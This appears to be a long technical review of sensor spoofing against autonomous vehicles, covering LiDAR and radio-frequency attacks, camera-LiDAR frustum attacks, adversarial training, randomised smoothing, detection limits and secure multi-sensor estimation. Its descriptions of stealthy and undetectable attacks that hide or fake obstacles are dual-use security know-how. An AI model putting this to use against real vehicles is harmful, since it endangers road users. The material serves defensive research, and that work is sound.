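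Finally, they attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. It stopped for a false wall while traveling at 15 km/h, and at 5 km/h it drove into an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. These tests used real hardware from the laser to the wheels, but at very low speeds. The fast tests measured only the detector's output, with no driving software reacting to it.

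In these tests, Autoware detected objects by grouping neighbouring points, without using a neural network. In 2019, the attack had worked only by exploiting a particular network, but six years later it worked on a vehicle whose object detection had no network to exploit. Adversarial training could not have prevented the false wall or restored the lost points.

It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial robotaxis. The researchers had no access to the private LiDARs that Waymo uses, and the 2023 study didn't cover sensors that measure distance with a continuous beam instead of pulses. The cost of such sensors has limited their use.

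### Defences inside the sensor

Attackers can also spoof a LiDAR with signals other than light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used radio waves to induce voltages in the circuits of five commercial LiDARs. They injected more than 16,000 controllable points into a VLP-16, compared with fewer than 3,000 for earlier laser attacks at the same rotation speed. They could also hide an object from 5 m away without aiming precisely.

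Some of these attacks interfere with a LiDAR's temperature sensor or motor sensor instead of imitating an echo. This can trigger the LiDAR's own fault protection, which may discard the points or turn the device off. Some models stayed off until somebody restarted them. A fingerprint can't prevent this, because the attack bypasses the measurement that the fingerprint protects. Shielding would address the cause more directly.

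Two defences from 2026 deal with the flood of laser pulses. The first recovers real echoes after the attack. LiDARs normally keep only the strongest peak of the light they receive in each direction. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) found that the received light often still contains the real echo, but it is weaker than the attacker's pulses.

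One defense compares the signals from receivers that measure at the same time. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it produces the same pattern in all of them, while real echoes differ because each laser hits a different part of the scene. A neural network labels each part of the signal as background, real echo or attack, and the software removes the attack before it calculates distances. The researchers trained the network only on simulated attacks, then tested it on a production-ready LiDAR. The defense recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests.

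This is a clear improvement on having no defence, but missing more than a quarter of hidden vehicles on the road is still dangerous. The defence is also learned, so an attacker might look for pulse patterns that it labels wrongly. Training included random variation in the attacker's timing, which helps against simple changes to the attack but doesn't show how the defence would perform against someone who knows the network.

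Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, instead made the fingerprint harder to match. Their prototype chip is meant to vary both the interval between two pulses and their relative strength. It would accept an echo only if

|Δ*t*′ − Δ*t*| ≤ τ and |*r*′ − *r*| ≤ η,

where Δ*t* and *r* are the interval and strength ratio that the LiDAR sent, Δ*t*′ and *r*′ are those it received, and τ and η are the tolerances. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the trip. If false pulses matched the interval 20% of the time and the ratio 10% of the time, and the two were independent, they would match both only 2% of the time.

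With a pedestrian 40 m away, this second check preserved 73% of the point cloud under attack, compared with none without it. The team used a real LiDAR and real attack pulses but only emulated the check, by scanning the scene twice at different laser strengths and applying the strength test to the recordings afterwards. They ran the experiment indoors, against one kind of flooding attack.

The design doesn't stop an attacker who returns the LiDAR's own pulses, because these carry the correct interval and ratio. But the copy can only arrive late, as with replayed satellite signals, so to make a car appear 20 m ahead, the attacker would need a device in the same direction and less than 20 m away.

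## Why a robust neural network does not stop a coherent spoof

The best-studied defences against adversarial examples change the learned function, *f*, to make it harder to fool. That is a sensible response to the 60-point LiDAR attack, which worked only because a network made an avoidable error. A spoofer who can fake the sensor data for a whole car doesn't need the network to make an error. A robust network is one that engineers have trained or certified to give the same output when its input changes within a stated limit, so whether it would resist this attack depends mostly on that limit.

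### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make its average error on the training examples small. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead minimised the average of

max *L*(θ, *y* + δ, *c*) over all δ in *S*,

where *c* is the right answer for the reading *y*, *L* measures how wrong the network is, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. In their experiments, *S* contained every change of at most ε per pixel.

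Training then alternates between attack and repair. The attack starts near a training image and takes several small steps, each increasing the network's error. If a step goes beyond the limit, the procedure moves the image back within it. The repair adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on the altered image. This repeats across the whole training set.

If the error is small for every change in *S*, then by definition no attack in *S* can succeed. In practice, though, the search may miss the worst change. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The searches all ended at errors of about the same size, which suggests that much larger errors are hard to find.

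None of this covers changes outside *S*. A network trained on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, has very little robustness at ε = 0.4, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

The 2017 networks classified 89% of attacked digits correctly, but only 46% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs. Those figures are now history. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the best results on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks that tests each of them with the same four attacks:

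| Images and limit per pixel | Robust network, ordinary images | Robust network, attacked images | Best non-robust network, ordinary images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so progress on this benchmark seems to have slowed. The most robust ImageNet network also misclassifies 21% of ordinary photographs, compared with 9% for the best network of any kind. A carmaker would have to accept more everyday mistakes to gain protection against changes of four brightness steps.

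### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing can give a proof of robustness for a particular image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a version that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, and has the network classify them all. The most common answer becomes the output.

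Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the network gives the most common answer with probability *p*A, and it gives the second most common with probability *p*B. The output then provably stays the same for every change smaller than

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

*R* is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

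With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof covers every possible network that would give the top answer for 99% of the noisy copies. The one whose answer an attacker could change most easily divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that network, a change of size 0.5 would lower the top answer's share from 99% to 91%, and a change of 1.16 would lower it to 50%, at which point another answer could win. Any other network with the same starting percentages keeps at least as large a share under the same change.

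The proof works for large networks because it makes no assumption about the network's design. The percentages alone can't prove a larger *R*, because for any change larger than *R*, some network with the same percentages would switch its answer. A particular network may well be stable further out.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified the right answer for 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, and for 12% at a radius of 3.0. Later versions of the method first remove the noise with a diffusion model, the type of network many image generators use. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found that this step makes images differ from the classifier's training data. They improved certified accuracy by training the classifier on the worst such cases (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025).

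*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger gain on CIFAR-10, but it measures the size of a perturbation differently, as the sum of all the changes to the image. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy was 81%, up from 29% for the best earlier method listed in the paper. The method treats the network as linear near each image instead of relying only on samples, so its guarantees presumably depend on how good that approximation is. Even if those guarantees hold, a total change of 3.0 is only enough to shift two pixels by half the brightness scale in all three colours.

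### The argument in four steps

Both methods protect a neighbourhood around a reading. The case against using them to stop a coherent spoof goes like this:

1. Robustness fixes the network's output only for readings near the true one.
2. A coherent spoof supplies the reading of another scene, which is usually far from the true reading.
3. An accurate network must report that other scene, because the same reading sometimes comes from the real thing.
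4. So the network's accuracy itself carries the deception through to the vehicle's decision.

The first two steps show only that the guarantee doesn't apply. The argument depends mostly on the third, which rules out the obvious remedy of making the guarantee larger.

Suppose the road ahead is empty and a smoothed network reports "no pedestrian" with the certified radius of 1.16 from above. The false scene has a pedestrian in it who occupies a region of 40 × 40 pixels, and each of the three colour values in each pixel differs from the empty road by 0.5. That makes 4,800 changed values, and the distance between the two images is

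√4,800 × 0.5 ≈ 34.6,

about 30 times the certified radius. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker could change only five colour values by 0.5, which is less than two whole pixels. Under the limits in the RobustBench table the gap is 16-fold or 32-fold, since 0.5 is 16 times 8/255 and 32 times 4/255.

The distances are similarly large for a LiDAR. If a spoofer moves 2,000 points from 30 m away to 20 m, the distance between the true and false readings is √2,000 × 10 m, or about 447 m. Ordinary errors of 3 cm per point would produce a distance of only 1.3 m.

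If a future method achieved a certified radius of 35 around the image of the empty road, the network would have to output "no pedestrian" for every image within that distance. One of those images shows a real pedestrian in the same place, so the certificate would guarantee that the car drives on.

More generally, if a network is right about both the empty road and the pedestrian, the two protected neighbourhoods can't overlap, so their radii can add up to at most 34.6. This limit comes from the scenes, and neither more computing power nor better training can raise it.

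A certificate can even make the deception look more trustworthy. The vehicle never has the true reading, so any certificate it calculates while driving applies to the reading it received. If a spoofer supplies a clear image of a pedestrian, nearly all the noisy copies will show a pedestrian too, and the network will report one with a large certified radius. The certificate correctly guarantees that small changes to the image wouldn't alter the answer, but not that anyone is standing in the road.

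### When a network is too robust

A network could ignore a real pedestrian because of its own robustness guarantee, and Tramèr and colleagues produced the same failure with handwritten digits. They call it excessive invariance, where a network keeps its answer after a change to the input that alters the right answer. This is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the network's answer but not the right one.

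Researchers altered images of digits to look more like a different digit, while staying within the usual limits on the size of the change. One attack was automatic and started from the most similar image of another digit. For the other, a member of the team edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

One of the networks they tested came with a proof that, for at least 87% of the standard test images, it would keep the right label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, the match rate was just 12%. The proof was still valid, since the network's labels had stayed the same as guaranteed, but people's labels had changed because many of the images now showed a different digit.

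Robustness made this worse. On automatically altered images that people relabeled at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network agreed with people's new label 51% of the time, while none of the five robust networks exceeded 27%. Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to clues that are reliable in the dataset but irrelevant to people. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. A change of 0.4 doesn't destroy that clue, so a network can rely on it and still pass the robustness test.

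They used digits because no other vision task had strongly robust networks at the time, but the geometry behind the result carries over to roads. In one ImageNet photograph, a change of size 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, and in another, a change of size 22 replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A network that ignored all changes of size 22 would therefore call the strawberry a hermit crab.

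They also point out that any set of images with small objects must have this problem, since a small change can cover the object. Small objects are common in driving. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night might be 10 pixels wide and 30 tall, with colour values that differ from the background by just under 0.1. The distance between this image and one of the empty road is then just under 3.0, a radius at which Cohen and colleagues could already certify some photographs in 2019. A network certified at that radius on the empty road would certainly miss this pedestrian.

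Some evidence suggests that the effect already occurs at standard limits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, however large the network and its training set became. In a small test, people's accuracy on the attacked images also levelled off near 90%, because about a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. At 8/255, then, the benchmark sometimes counts a network's answer as an error when it reflects a real change in the image.

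To solve this, a better measure of distance would have to put every image of an empty road closer to other images of empty roads than to any image with a pedestrian. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Robustness without any distance limit

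The case should not rest entirely on distance limits, because some researchers want to drop them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any image that unmistakably shows either a bird or a bicycle. A defending model may abstain, but it loses if it makes a single confident mistake. A model that survived this contest would be robust in a much stronger sense than anything in the RobustBench table.

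A robust network would still accept a coherent spoof. Human judges in the contest decide the right answer by looking at the image, so if a spoofed image clearly shows a bicycle, "bicycle" is correct under the rules and the attack fails. The contest measures whether a model classifies images correctly, not whether the images came from the street. The survey by Modas and colleagues similarly treats counterfeiting a signal and making a classifier mislabel an object as different goals.

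Abstaining doesn't help either. Under the rules, a model must answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. If an attacker could produce perfect copies of such images, the model would answer on at least 80% of the copies too.

### The limit on any detector

The example of the copies is one case of a general limit that applies to programs built to detect spoofing as well as to networks that recognise objects.

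Let *P* be the distribution of readings that a real pedestrian in a certain place might produce, and let *Q* be the distribution of spoofed readings. A detector, however complicated, divides the possible readings into a set *A* that triggers an alarm and a set that doesn't. *P*(*A*) is then the false-alarm rate, and *Q*(*A*) is the rate at which the detector catches spoofs.

If real and spoofed pedestrians produce the same distribution of sensor readings, any detector that relies on those readings will flag both at the same rate. A detector that catches 90% of the spoofed pedestrians will also reject 90% of the real ones. Raising an alarm at random 90% of the time would work equally well.

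If the distributions differ slightly, the detector's advantage is at most

*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*),

where TV is the total variation distance, defined as the largest gap that any choice of *A* can produce. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. With a TV of 0.1, a detector that rejects 1% of real pedestrians can catch at most 11% of the spoofed ones. And 1% is already a lot of false alarms for a system that checks ten readings a second.

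Control engineers worked this out for machines that steer themselves using sensor feedback. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) proves that an attack is strictly stealthy if and only if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between attacked and normal outputs is zero. KL divergence is another measure of how different two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are the same. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) explains that, in practice, no detector catches a strictly stealthy attack more often than it raises false alarms.

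*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) extends the result to systems that control themselves partly through perception, and to attacks that are only nearly perfect. It uses the inequality

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

A KL divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the detector's advantage to about 0.10, and a divergence of 0.1 limits it to about 0.31.

These papers compare a system under attack with the same system running normally. For a spoofed pedestrian, the relevant comparison is with real pedestrians. Comparing the spoof with an empty road would make detection look easy because the readings differ, but a real pedestrian would also change the readings.

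### What prior knowledge can add

When the reading can't tell a spoof from the real thing, the only remaining evidence is how likely each of them was beforehand. In Bayesian form,

P(spoof | *y*) / P(real | *y*) = [P(spoof) / P(real)] × [*p*(*y* | spoof) / *p*(*y* | real)].

The left side is the odds of a spoof after the vehicle receives the reading. On the right, the first ratio is the odds before the reading, and the second is the probability of the reading if there is a spoof divided by its probability if there is not. For a perfect coherent spoof, the second ratio is 1, so the reading does not change the odds.

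Suppose that on one city street, a real pedestrian stands in the lane on one trip in 1,000 and a spoofed one appears on one trip in 10 million. When the car's sensors show a pedestrian there, the odds are still 10,000 to 1 that the pedestrian is real, so the car should brake.

Many false scenes are much less plausible than this, and a good driving model should account for that. This is the best argument against the third step. In a closed motorway tunnel, a real pedestrian might appear on only one trip in 100 million. At the same spoofing rate, the odds are 10 to 1 that the pedestrian is fake. A model that takes location into account would rightly treat such a detection as suspect, and an accurate one need not report a real person.

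The car should probably brake anyway. There is still a 1 in 11 chance that the person is real, so braking is the better choice if hitting them would be more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary stop. Suspecting a spoof can easily change the vehicle's estimate of what is in the scene without changing what it should do.

The rate of spoofing is also hard to estimate because attackers choose when and where to act. If cars ignored every pedestrian in tunnels, an attacker would move to a city street, and a real person whose car had broken down in a tunnel would be in serious danger.

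Prior knowledge of which scenes are common can even help the attacker. An empty road is more common than a road with a stopped car, so a spoof that hides the car produces the more likely scene. A GNSS position one street away is about as plausible as the true one, at least until the software compares it with the car's previous position. The prior helps most against absurd scenes, such as a car in the middle of a lake, which a competent spoofer has no reason to choose.

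### Real spoofs are imperfect

The second step assumes that the attacker can supply the reading of another scene. No real attacker does this perfectly. Even the best LiDAR drawings of a car jumped between frames. So *P* and *Q* differ in practice, and a detector can use the difference.

The outcome of a spoof depends on how carefully the attacker distributes the error. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) simulates two attacks that add false offsets to sensor measurements. The system uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next measurement and corrects its estimate when that measurement arrives. An alarm sounds if the measurement is too far from the prediction, with the threshold set for a 0.5% false alarm rate.

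Both attacks shifted the system's estimate by a similar amount. The random offsets kept the alarm above its threshold throughout the attack, while the optimised offsets pushed it above the threshold only briefly at the start. A detector that catches crude spoofs may therefore miss careful ones that do as much damage.

Small imperfections can add up, though. If each frame contributes a KL divergence of 0.01 and the errors are independent, 100 frames contribute 1.0, and the limit on the detector's advantage rises from 0.10 to 0.80. At ten frames a second, that takes ten seconds. This is only an upper limit, so a detector may not reach 0.80, and a vehicle heading for a false obstacle may not have ten seconds. Still, an attacker has to be much more precise to sustain a deception than to start one.

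Robustness does little to stop a coherent spoof and can help the attacker. A robust network ignores small differences between readings, and a spoofer's imperfections are often small differences. If a spoofed image is within the certified radius of a real image of a pedestrian, the network is guaranteed to classify both the same way. This gives the attacker a margin of error, which is tiny at a radius of 1.16 but grows as robustness improves. Catching the imperfections calls for a separate detector that is sensitive to the small differences the recognition network should ignore.

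### Training on spoofed readings

Engineers could also record spoofed readings, label them as fake and add them to the training data. Whether this works depends on how the spoofed readings differ from real ones. If every recorded spoof jumps by 35 cm between frames, a network that processes several frames can learn to reject such jumps.

Gilmer and colleagues analyse this kind of contest by asking who moves first. An attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model always produces readings from a fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples and train on them, which is a significant advantage. If the attacker moves second and adapts to the new model, the old samples no longer represent the attack.

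The defender's advantage depends on telling the attacker's distribution of inputs from the ordinary one, and a coherent spoofer tries to make the two identical. A coherent spoof can therefore be hard to defend against, even though the earlier reasoning suggests it should be easy because it doesn't depend on the model. A fake car made of LiDAR points looks the same whichever network processes it.

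If the attacker succeeds, the spoofed readings added to the training data match real ones but carry the opposite label. Suppose there are 900 readings of real pedestrians and 100 spoofed readings that match them. The most accurate network possible will report a 90% chance of a real pedestrian for all 1,000, because nothing in the readings separates the two groups. If the engineers add 800 more spoofed readings to balance the groups, it will report 50% for all of them. That 50% reflects the proportions of the training set and doesn't measure how common spoofing is on the road. If the network then ignores anything below 60%, it will miss all the real pedestrians.

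So training on spoofs is worth doing against equipment with known flaws, and it will need repeating when the equipment improves.

### Where robustness does help

Many spoofers can't produce a complete false scene and have to rely on an error in *f*, as the 60-point LiDAR attack did. In such a case an accurate network would report no car, so the third step fails and the four-step argument doesn't apply.

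Against the partial LiDAR attacks, adversarial training helped far less than SVF, the defence that builds occlusion into the network. This fits the first step of the argument, since moving a few dozen points by several metres is a large change and adversarial training prepares a network only for small ones.

An experiment shows how unreliable robust networks can be outside that neighbourhood. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed. Ten people saw each picture, and each had to choose between the two networks' answers.

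The four networks agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the pictures made to target them, while the other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because when two networks disagree and a person must pick one of their answers, exactly one network matches that person. A network that categorised pictures as people do could still have reached about 86%, which would have lowered the others' scores, but none came close.

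The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to create the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Networks that were more robust on the standard benchmark did not agree with people more closely. The pictures look odd and are very different from road scenes, but the result gives little reason to expect that a network that resists tiny changes will also judge half-drawn cars well.

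The right kind of robustness still makes an attack harder, as occlusion checks do for LiDAR spoofers. A robust network can therefore be why an attacker needs a coherent spoof.

### The narrower conclusion

Robust networks are of some use against spoofing, but the objections do not remove a basic limit. If spoofed readings have the same distribution as real readings of a plausible scene, across all the sensors and the whole period that the software uses, no way of processing those readings can accept the real scene and reject the false one. Prior knowledge can make the software more likely to reject the spoofed readings, but it will then be equally likely to reject real readings of the same scene.

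The claim applies equally to neural networks, to a GNSS receiver with no trained parts, and to a human driver who has only the vehicle's readings.

The condition about distributions is hard to meet, and few published attacks come close to meeting it for a whole vehicle. Most opportunities for defence lie in making it harder still. The vehicle can use another sensor or data from a longer period, which gives the attacker more to imitate, or it can receive signals that carry proof of their origin.

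## What checks across sensors and over time can reveal

An extra sensor gives an attacker more to imitate, and a majority vote among sensors can reject a false reading. If three sensors, each accurate to about 0.2 m, measure the distance to the car in front as 10.0, 10.1 and 13.0 m, at least one reading must be false. If the attacker could reach only one sensor, the third reading must be the false one, and the vehicle can keep driving, using a distance of about 10 m.

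An attacker who controls two of three sensors can make both report 13.0 m while the third correctly reports 10.0 m. A majority vote then selects 13.0 m and discards the only true reading. The disagreement still shows that something is wrong, but the same three readings would appear if the car really were 13.0 m away and the attacker had falsified one sensor. With just two sensors, readings of 10.0 m and 13.0 m show that there is an attack or a fault, but not which sensor is responsible.

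For *p* equivalent sensors, of which an attacker falsifies *q*, the general rule is:

- The vehicle can detect the attack if *q* < *p*, because at least one true reading remains to contradict the false ones.
- It can correct the attack if *q* < *p*/2, because the true readings are then in the majority.

| Equivalent sensors | Most false readings it can always detect | Most false readings it can always correct |
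|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

An attacker who controls three of five sensors still loses a vote among them if the three false readings don't match each other. But in a coherent spoof, all the sensors report the same false distance, so nothing contradicts it and no detector can distinguish it from a true one.

### Sensors that measure different things

Cars rarely carry several interchangeable sensors. GNSS gives a position, wheel sensors give a speed, and software has to relate the two over time. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out how many sensors with false readings such a system can tolerate.

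They describe the system by its state *x*, a list of numbers such as position and speed. A known matrix *A* turns the state at one moment into the state at the next, and another matrix, *C*, turns the state into sensor readings. The attacker picks up to *q* sensors and adds anything at all to their readings. The vehicle can always recover the true state after *T* readings if and only if

|supp(*Cz*) ∪ supp(*CAz*) ∪ … ∪ supp(*CA*ᵀ⁻¹*z*)| > 2*q* for every *z* ≠ 0.

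Here *z* is the difference between two possible starting states, and "supp" lists the sensors whose readings would differ between them. The left side counts the sensors that would show a difference at least once during the *T* readings.

The count has to exceed 2*q* because otherwise the attacker could falsify at least half of the sensors that distinguish the two states. If only two sensors can distinguish state *a* from state *b* and the attacker falsifies one, one sensor's readings fit *a* and the other's fit *b*, so either could be the true state.

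*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) uses sparse observability to describe how many false sensors a system can correct for. A system is *s*-sparse observable if the remaining readings still determine its state after any *s* sensors are removed. Correcting for *q* false sensors requires 2*q*-sparse observability.

A car on a straight road shows why counting sensors can mislead. Its state is its position and speed. GNSS and a LiDAR that matches the surroundings to a map both measure position, and a third sensor measures wheel speed. Two trips at the same speed that start 50 m apart differ only in their GNSS and LiDAR readings. To guarantee correction, the trips would have to differ in more than twice as many sensors as are false, so the car can't always correct even one false position sensor, although three equivalent sensors could.

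Speed is easier to work out. If the two trips have different speeds, the wheel sensor shows the difference immediately, and both position sensors show it one reading later. All three sensors can distinguish the trips, so the car can work out its speed even if one of them is false. Checking over time makes this possible, but the number of false sensors the car can correct for stops growing once each sensor has given as many readings as there are numbers in the state, in this case two.

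Fawzi and colleagues proved that the number of correctable sensors is always below *p*/2, and that almost all systems reach the highest whole number below it. However, "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, whereas real sensors are chosen to measure specific quantities. A wheel sensor, for example, measures only speed. The car in the example is an exception to the second result, and real vehicles probably often are too.

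The result also assumes a linear system without noise and an attacker who attacks the same sensors throughout. Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) defines sparse observability for nonlinear systems, and *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) uses it to build a detector for noisy systems. *Sparsity in control problems*, a review from October 2026, still gives the limit as half the sensors.

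### Attacks that stay consistent over time

If the attacker in the example shifts the readings of both position sensors by 50 m from the start of the trip, the wheel sensor can't reveal it, because the car's readings are identical to those of a car that started 50 m further along.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied such attacks in general. The second part of *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) gives the formal definition. An attack *u* is undetectable if there are starting states *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that

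*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at every moment *t*.

The left side is what the sensors report during the attack, and the right side is what they would report without an attack if the system had started at *x*₂. This is close to the definition of a coherent spoof, with the trip from *x*₂ as the false scene. An attack is unidentifiable if falsifying a different set of sensors, no larger than the set actually attacked, would explain the readings equally well. With the two sensors that report 10.0 and 13.0 m, the vehicle can detect an attack but cannot tell which one is false.

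Pasqualetti and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor. A static monitor checks only whether readings from the same moment are consistent, and attackers can easily design false measurements that pass. A dynamic monitor also accounts for how the system moves, which makes undetectable attacks much harder to design. An active monitor also adds small test signals. For example, a car might tap its brakes and check whether the readings change.

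Active monitors are provably no more powerful than dynamic ones against the strongest attacks. The attacker in the 50 m example adds an offset to the true readings, so when the car brakes, the false readings change along with the true ones. Braking or another test signal does catch an attacker who replaces the readings with a recording, because the recording doesn't respond.

Undetectable attacks may be rare in practice. In the theory, the attacker knows every detail of the system and its full state at all times, and has unlimited computing power. A real car would also check its position against buildings and lane markings, so the attacker would have to falsify the camera images to match.

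In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, the source of the earlier bound for nearly perfect attacks, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic considered attackers who can do that. They studied systems that steer partly by learned perception and that drift away from their intended path if nothing corrects them. The attacker lets a small deviation grow and removes it from every reading, so the vehicle appears to be on course and the controller makes no correction. Such a deviation can become dangerous quickly, since a car pointing 1° off its lane at 50 km/h drifts 1.2 m sideways in five seconds.

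They also found that a controller that returns the system to its path faster can make stealthy attacks easier, because it keeps the readings close to normal. However, the attacker needs a model of how the system moves, a good estimate of its true state, and the ability to alter both the camera images and the other readings. For a car, that means continuously producing the view from a slightly different position, which would be difficult from the roadside.

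### Why two sensors can count as one

The thresholds count sensors that an attacker has to falsify separately. In a real vehicle, one false signal can affect several sensors.

If a spinning LiDAR takes a tenth of a second per rotation, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m during each one. Software has to correct the point cloud for this movement, and Zhang and colleagues note that it may use GNSS to do so. If it does, false satellite signals can distort the LiDAR data too, so a single attack could corrupt both sensors in the car with two position sensors.

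Later stages of the software also use the vehicle's estimated position. Zhang and colleagues shifted a vehicle's position by less than a metre in recorded data, which moved every other road user relative to the map. In one case, the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the first, even though the detector and tracker had worked correctly.

Sensors can also have unequal influence. If software gives LiDAR a weight of 90% and the camera 10%, a true camera reading of 10.0 m corrects a false LiDAR reading of 13.0 m only to 12.7 m. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, found a similar imbalance in driving software that combines cameras with LiDAR. Attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, because the software relied on LiDAR for the 3D position of objects. Attacks on the LiDAR could cause emergency braking or collisions.

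The attacker in that paper changes the data from inside the sensor, for example through malicious hardware, so the results don't measure how easily someone could do the same with a laser. But the imbalance is in the fusion software and doesn't depend on how the false points got there. A monitor that checked for disagreement between the sensors reduced the success rate of attacks that create false objects to below 20%.

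Even with equal weights, the software needs a rule for when sensors disagree about whether an object is there. If any one sensor can trigger the brakes, an attacker needs to fool only one to make the car stop for a false obstacle, but must fool all of them to hide a real one. Requiring all sensors to agree before braking reverses these requirements. No rule is best against both attacks, but a majority vote among three sensors forces the attacker to fool two in either case.

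### Points in line with a real car

A comparison between sensors can also be too loose to catch false objects. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tested ordinary LiDAR spoofing, which places false points where the camera image shows no car. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four systems tested that combine the two sensors. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

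They then put the false points in line with a real car. A single camera can't measure distance, so the box the software draws around a car in the image fits a range of distances. All the places that fit the box form a pyramid, called a frustum, with its tip at the camera. LiDAR points anywhere in that pyramid match the box if the software compares only directions.

In one example, the real car was 25 m away and returned 238 LiDAR points. Twenty false points, placed at random about 7 m behind it, made the fusion software report the car there instead. The software allows only one 3D object for each box in the camera image, so the false car replaced the real one.

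The attack requires much less than a coherent spoof. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but doesn't need to know anything about the network or tamper with the camera. No ordinary scene fits all the readings, because the real car is still in the point cloud and would hide most of any object behind it. The attack succeeds because the software doesn't check for this inconsistency.

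Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven systems using recorded drives from KITTI, with 2 to 200 false points at different distances. For nearly 100% of target cars 15 to 40 m away, at least one combination of these settings created a false object. An attacker on the road can't try every combination on the same frame, so this figure is not the success rate of a single attack. Hiding the real car was harder, but at 35 m at least one combination worked for about half the cars on every system except EPNET.

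Existing checks did poorly. CARLO, the occlusion check that looks for laser light passing through a reported car, failed to stop between 92% and 100% of the attacks that succeeded without it. When the false points are behind a real car, most of the light in that direction stops at the real car, so CARLO finds few points behind the false car. In principle, a check for solid objects in front of the detection should do better. The car's apparent size in the camera image might also help, but only as a rough guide.

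Checking detections over time didn't offer much protection either. In a simulated junction, the attacker moved 65 false points towards the vehicle in ten steps over two seconds. The tracker used a standard test that rejects detections too far from an object's predicted position. The detector reported the false car and the tracker accepted it in eight of the ten steps. The software then predicted a collision in just over a second. On a simulated motorway, five steps within one second made the car ahead seem to accelerate away, which could lead adaptive cruise control to speed up.

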